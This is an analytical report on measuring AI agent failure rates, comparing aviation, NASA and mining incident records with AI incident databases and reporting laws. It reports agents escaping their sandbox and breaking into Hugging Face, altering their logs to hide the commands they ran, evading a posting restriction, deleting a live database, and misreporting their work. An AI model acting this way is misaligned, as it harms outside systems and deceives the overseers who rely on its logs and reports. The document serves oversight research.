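A more capable machine should avoid many of the older failures. An agent with general knowledge wouldn't need a special rule to reject Schiaparelli's negative altitude estimate. A current programming agent could probably find Remote Agent's deadlock by reading the code. But no published test seems to have given an AI agent the readings that led to the loss of Schiaparelli or Hitomi, with the same few seconds or hours to respond.

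The closest evidence is about avoiding damage rather than repairing faults. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates of 25.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 per cent for Mythos Preview on a test of destructive actions on live systems. This is a large improvement on the kind of mistake an agent running on Opus 4.6 made when it deleted PocketOS's database. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from greater capability and how much from training aimed at this behaviour.

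Greater capability can also make misconduct more likely to succeed. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack in AISI's scenarios, the reasons they gave were mostly practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. The attempt rate rose from 0 to 7 to 32 per cent across three successive OpenAI models, and from 8 to 60 per cent between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Those increases are uncertain, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of room and GPT-6 Astra usually treated its tools' results as fabricated. Anthropic's later models reversed the trend, at least in tests.

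The size of that reversal depends on the test. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Mythos 5.1 attempted an attack in 0.3 per cent of AISI's scenarios, but Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of its own simulations, down from roughly 80 per cent for the earlier model. Neither test estimates how often the model would act this way in ordinary use.

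Even if models really do misbehave less often, the total harm may not fall. *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview tests, reports that Anthropic considered the model its best aligned so far and also probably its greatest alignment risk. Both can be true, because if a new model misbehaves a tenth as often but does 20 times as much damage each time, the expected harm doubles.

In the replays with enough added evidence, Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer when asked whether the attack would harm a real person. Developers could have a system put that question to a separate copy before any action that affects outsiders, and block the action if the answer is yes. This would probably have stopped many of the attacks in those replays. It would have been less reliable in the original run, where Mythos 5 had less evidence that the maintainer was real and a summary that called real people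 personas.

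## What makes a failure record usable, and whether AI agents have one

Tests can show that a newer model behaves better under test conditions, but they don't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. That requires a record of ordinary use, like the one the US Air Force kept for its drones. The Air Force record depends on a fixed definition of an accident, a duty to report, logged data, a body that investigates, and a count of the hours flown.

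If the definition of a failure changes, the count can fall without any gain in safety, as partly happened when the Air Force raised its cost threshold for a Class A mishap. If reporting is voluntary, the count depends on who chooses to report. Without a measure of exposure, such as flight hours, ten crashes could mean that an aircraft is dangerous or just that it flies a lot.

### Three ways to investigate an accident

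NASA declares a "Type A" mishap when a mission fails at a cost to the government of more than $1 million, which triggers its most detailed kind of investigation. After DART hit its target satellite, both craft were still in orbit, so the investigation board had no wreckage to examine and worked from radio data, hardware tests and simulations. NASA headquarters later rejected the board's finding against a type of contract that left most design decisions to the contractor, replying that such contracts were fine with proper review and management.

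NASA did not release the full report because it contained information restricted by US export rules. According to the Associated Press article *DART Mission Mishap Report Won't be Released, NASA Says*, the agency shared the findings internally with people who asked for them or needed them. The public summary explains the causes well but leaves out the board's detailed recommendations, so an outside company building a docking spacecraft could not see everything the board advised.

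The Air Force usually investigates a serious crash twice. A safety board tries to prevent the next accident and can promise witnesses confidentiality so they will admit mistakes. A separate accident board gathers evidence that the Air Force can publish and lawyers can use. This is a sensible way to get candid testimony without keeping everything secret, although outsiders never see the more candid report.

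The incident summaries from Western Australia's mines are much shorter. One entry in WorkSafe Mines Safety's *Traffic management and vehicle interaction* records that a light vehicle hit the rear trailer of a slow-moving road train, causing "significant damage but no injuries". That is enough to warn another mine about the hazard, but it doesn't explain why the driver failed to stop or give the number of kilometres such vehicles cover between collisions.

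| | NASA | US Air Force | Western Australia's mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an investigation | A failed mission costing over $1 million | A Class A mishap | Events that mines must report |
| What the public gets | For DART, a summary | Accident board reports and yearly rates | Short summaries and a few longer reports |
| Exposure | A small number of very different missions | Flight hours | Not published with the summaries |

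### What the AI incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, which relies on contributions from the public, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. It includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" implicating an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about the same event and also lists hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. Both the database and the monitor cover all kinds of AI, so agents make up only part of either count.

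These incident databases depend on news coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The deletion of PocketOS's database became widely known because the company's founder wrote about it. If a firm quietly restored its data instead, the incident would not appear in these records.

*A pragmatic classification framework* argues that, because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. That is fair, but calculating a failure rate also requires a measure of exposure, meaning how much the systems were used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes dividing the number of incidents by a proxy for exposure, correcting for late reports, and using Google search trends to separate a rise in danger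 from a rise in public attention. The accuracy of the resulting rate would depend heavily on how well the proxy tracked real use.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents the most useful collection of agent incidents, built from public sources. The researchers found 602 candidate events, merged the duplicates and kept 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. They also separated real harm from demonstrations of possible harm, which most databases don't do consistently.

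| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw that someone found and disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 38 per cent of the records. Excluding disclosed flaws and research demonstrations would raise the share to 89 per cent without any change in how dangerous the agents were. The percentage mostly reflects how many researchers were publishing, and Kumar and colleagues state that the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates.

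Among the registry's records in which a generative AI system acted, 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8 per cent of those about systems that needed a person's approval. This gap is not strong evidence for requiring approval, because most of it could come from how people discovered the events. The approval group contains only two records of attacks in real use or failures without an attacker, while the fully autonomous group has 33.

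### What developers must report by law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The third draft of the Act's accompanying code of practice, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), would also require companies that sign it to give the authorities the chain of events and a root cause analysis. That is close to what a mishap board produces, although the company would be investigating itself.

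The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. These were due to take effect in August 2026, but Verdantix's *The Omnibus Might’ve Parked The EU AI Act For Now* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary programming agent would probably not count as high-risk even then.

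California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to the legal text on Counsel Stack, a report has to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

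In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability when some of its agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A deputy director at the emergency office told state lawmakers on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why developers don't have to report some incidents. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and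 only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena note that officials often can't judge deception or future risk without the information a report would provide.

Western Australia's mine code has a better trigger for reporting, since it requires a report when a truck fails to stop when ordered to, even if nobody is hurt. A similar rule for AI would require a report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission or keeps working after someone tells it to stop. Developers could check their logs for both conditions without first determining what the agent intended. The rule would produce many reports of minor incidents, so it would need a short form for them.

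California's SB 53 may change. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). But reporting to the state still doesn't make the reports public. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that nobody in government can tell how often models have escaped at companies that did not disclose it.

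### Investigating by invitation

Without a legal duty to report failures, developers choose what to disclose to the public. OpenAI published a 37-page account of the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A developer can disclose only the failures it notices. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face announced the breach on the 16th. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, it found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, which is a serious gap. The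 investigation of NEAR's failed engine burn would have been much less useful if the board had withheld the command script.

OpenAI also invited in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the terms:

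- OpenAI chose the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July.
- Earlier incidents, the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's response were outside the scope.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR could describe the general terms of the investigation.

METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its analysis. It also admits that, in some decisions about wording and redactions, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. That concern is understandable because METR relies on invitations, which an Air Force accident board doesn't need.

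Unlike the systems in the older records, the agents had worked out how to make their logs show a different command from the one they ran. METR found such changes, all of them small, in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. The NEAR spacecraft also lost its detailed flight record, but by accident. When an agent can alter its own log, investigators need a second log that the agent can't access.

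The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". Future investigations will probably have to do the same, and should check a random sample by hand.

### No failures in 10,000 runs

Suppose a developer tests an agent 10,000 times and it never deletes anything it shouldn't. These numbers are invented, but the calculation applies to any clean test. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate is

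3 ÷ 10,000 runs = 3 destructive acts per 10,000 runs.

If customers then run the agent a million times a day, the limit allows

1,000,000 × 3 ÷ 10,000 = 300 destructive acts a day.

The true number could be zero, but the test can't rule out 300 a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take 3 million runs without a failure.

Even this limit holds only if the runs are independent and ordinary use resembles the tests. Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may have different faults from the one they tested. The Air Force could treat one year's flight hours as evidence about the next because most of the aircraft were the same. An unchanged model can also become more dangerous if a customer gives it new tools or wider access. And an agent that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

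Tests can also be too short to reveal a failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that took an hour to find a way out of its restricted environment so that it could post its results on a public website. It had been told to post them only to an internal channel. Earlier models had given up. Half-hour tests would have missed this failure, however many were run. OpenAI writes that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, and it now builds new tests from failures it has observed.

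Leaving an unusual kind of task out of testing can matter more than running too few tests. Suppose 1 per cent of the million daily runs are of a kind the developer never tested, and the agent does something destructive in 5 per cent of those. That makes 500 destructive acts a day, above the supposed limit of 300, even if the agent does nothing destructive in the other runs.

A clean result also depends on what the testers look for. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of web agents in which, in nearly 40 per cent of successful tasks, the agents broke the safety rules they had been given. A test that checked only whether the agent finished the job would have recorded all of these tasks as successes.

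### Hours, tasks, actions or permissions

Aviation settled on flight hours, though even these can mislead. AI agents have no standard unit yet, and each candidate has a weakness.

| Unit of exposure | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hours run | Easy to log | A faster model does more in an hour, and waiting counts as work |
| Tasks | Matches what users ask for | A task can last a minute or several days |
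| Actions | Close to the moment of harm | Reading a file counts as much as deleting one |
| Tasks with a risky permission | Counts only work that could do serious damage | An agent may find access nobody meant to give it |

Whether problems are counted per message or per session can change a comparison considerably. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted the problems that made developers object in real sessions with programming agents. Agents inside a code editor had 0.132 problems per user message, 2.6 times the rate of 0.051 for agents run from a command line. But command-line sessions are longer, with a median of five messages instead of three. If the rates stay the same throughout a session, a median session has about 0.40 problems in an editor and 0.26 on the command line, a ratio of only 1.6.

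Destructive acts are probably best counted per task in which the agent had permission to do serious damage. If a company's agents perform a million tasks and wrongly delete live data ten times, the rate is one deletion per 100,000 tasks. But if only 20,000 of those tasks had access to live data, the rate among them is one in 2,000. Adding another million tasks without that access would halve the first rate and leave the second unchanged.

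The failures need a counting rule too. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but Kumar and colleagues' registry counts a whole campaign as one record. Either count is valid, depending on whether the aim is to measure how many agents misbehaved or how often separate incidents began.

Developers could readily publish exposure data, since they run many of the agents on their own computers and charge for their use. So far outsiders have only partial figures. METR reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the attack, so the 700 attackers would be very roughly 1 to 4 per cent of the total. OpenAI removed some figures from METR's report to protect its intellectual property.

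### What the published failure rates measure

Some figures that look like failure rates count companies instead of failures. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey by Sinch, a communications company, in which 74 per cent of large firms had withdrawn or shut down an agent they had deployed. A firm that withdrew one agent out of a thousand counts the same as a firm that withdrew its only one. The figure was 81 per cent among firms with mature oversight of their agents, perhaps because they notice more failures. A regulator that ranked firms by reported failures could therefore punish those that monitor their agents best.

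Tang and colleagues come closest to measuring a real failure rate for deployed agents. They collected 20,574 sessions that developers had made public between September 2024 and April 2026, and used an AI model to find and classify 16,118 problems. About 90 per cent only wasted the developer's time or reduced their trust. Another 1,361 caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewritten project history and deleted unsaved work.

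Eleven hard-to-reverse cases in 20,574 sessions is about 5 per 10,000. Allowing for chance alone, the rate could be anywhere from roughly 3 to 10 per 10,000. The classification adds more uncertainty, because the AI model that rated the severity of the damage agreed with human experts only 64 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent of the cases it rated as easily reversed were actually hard to reverse, the number of hard-to-reverse cases would more than double.

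The developers had also chosen to share their sessions, so private company projects are largely missing. The number of problems per message fell over the period, and newer models may do better still. But a growing share of the problems involved breaking a developer's explicit instructions or misreporting the work.

The biggest limitation for judging unsupervised agents is that Tang and colleagues counted a problem only when a developer objected to it. Developers were present to catch mistakes early, and in 91 per cent of the cases where a session showed how a problem was resolved, a developer had pushed back first. As with the safe-mode figures for spacecraft, the rate describes the machine and its supervisors together. If an agent deleted something overnight and nobody complained in the session, this method would record no failure. Measuring agents that work alone would require comparing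 files and accounts before and after each run, and checking every change against what the user had allowed.
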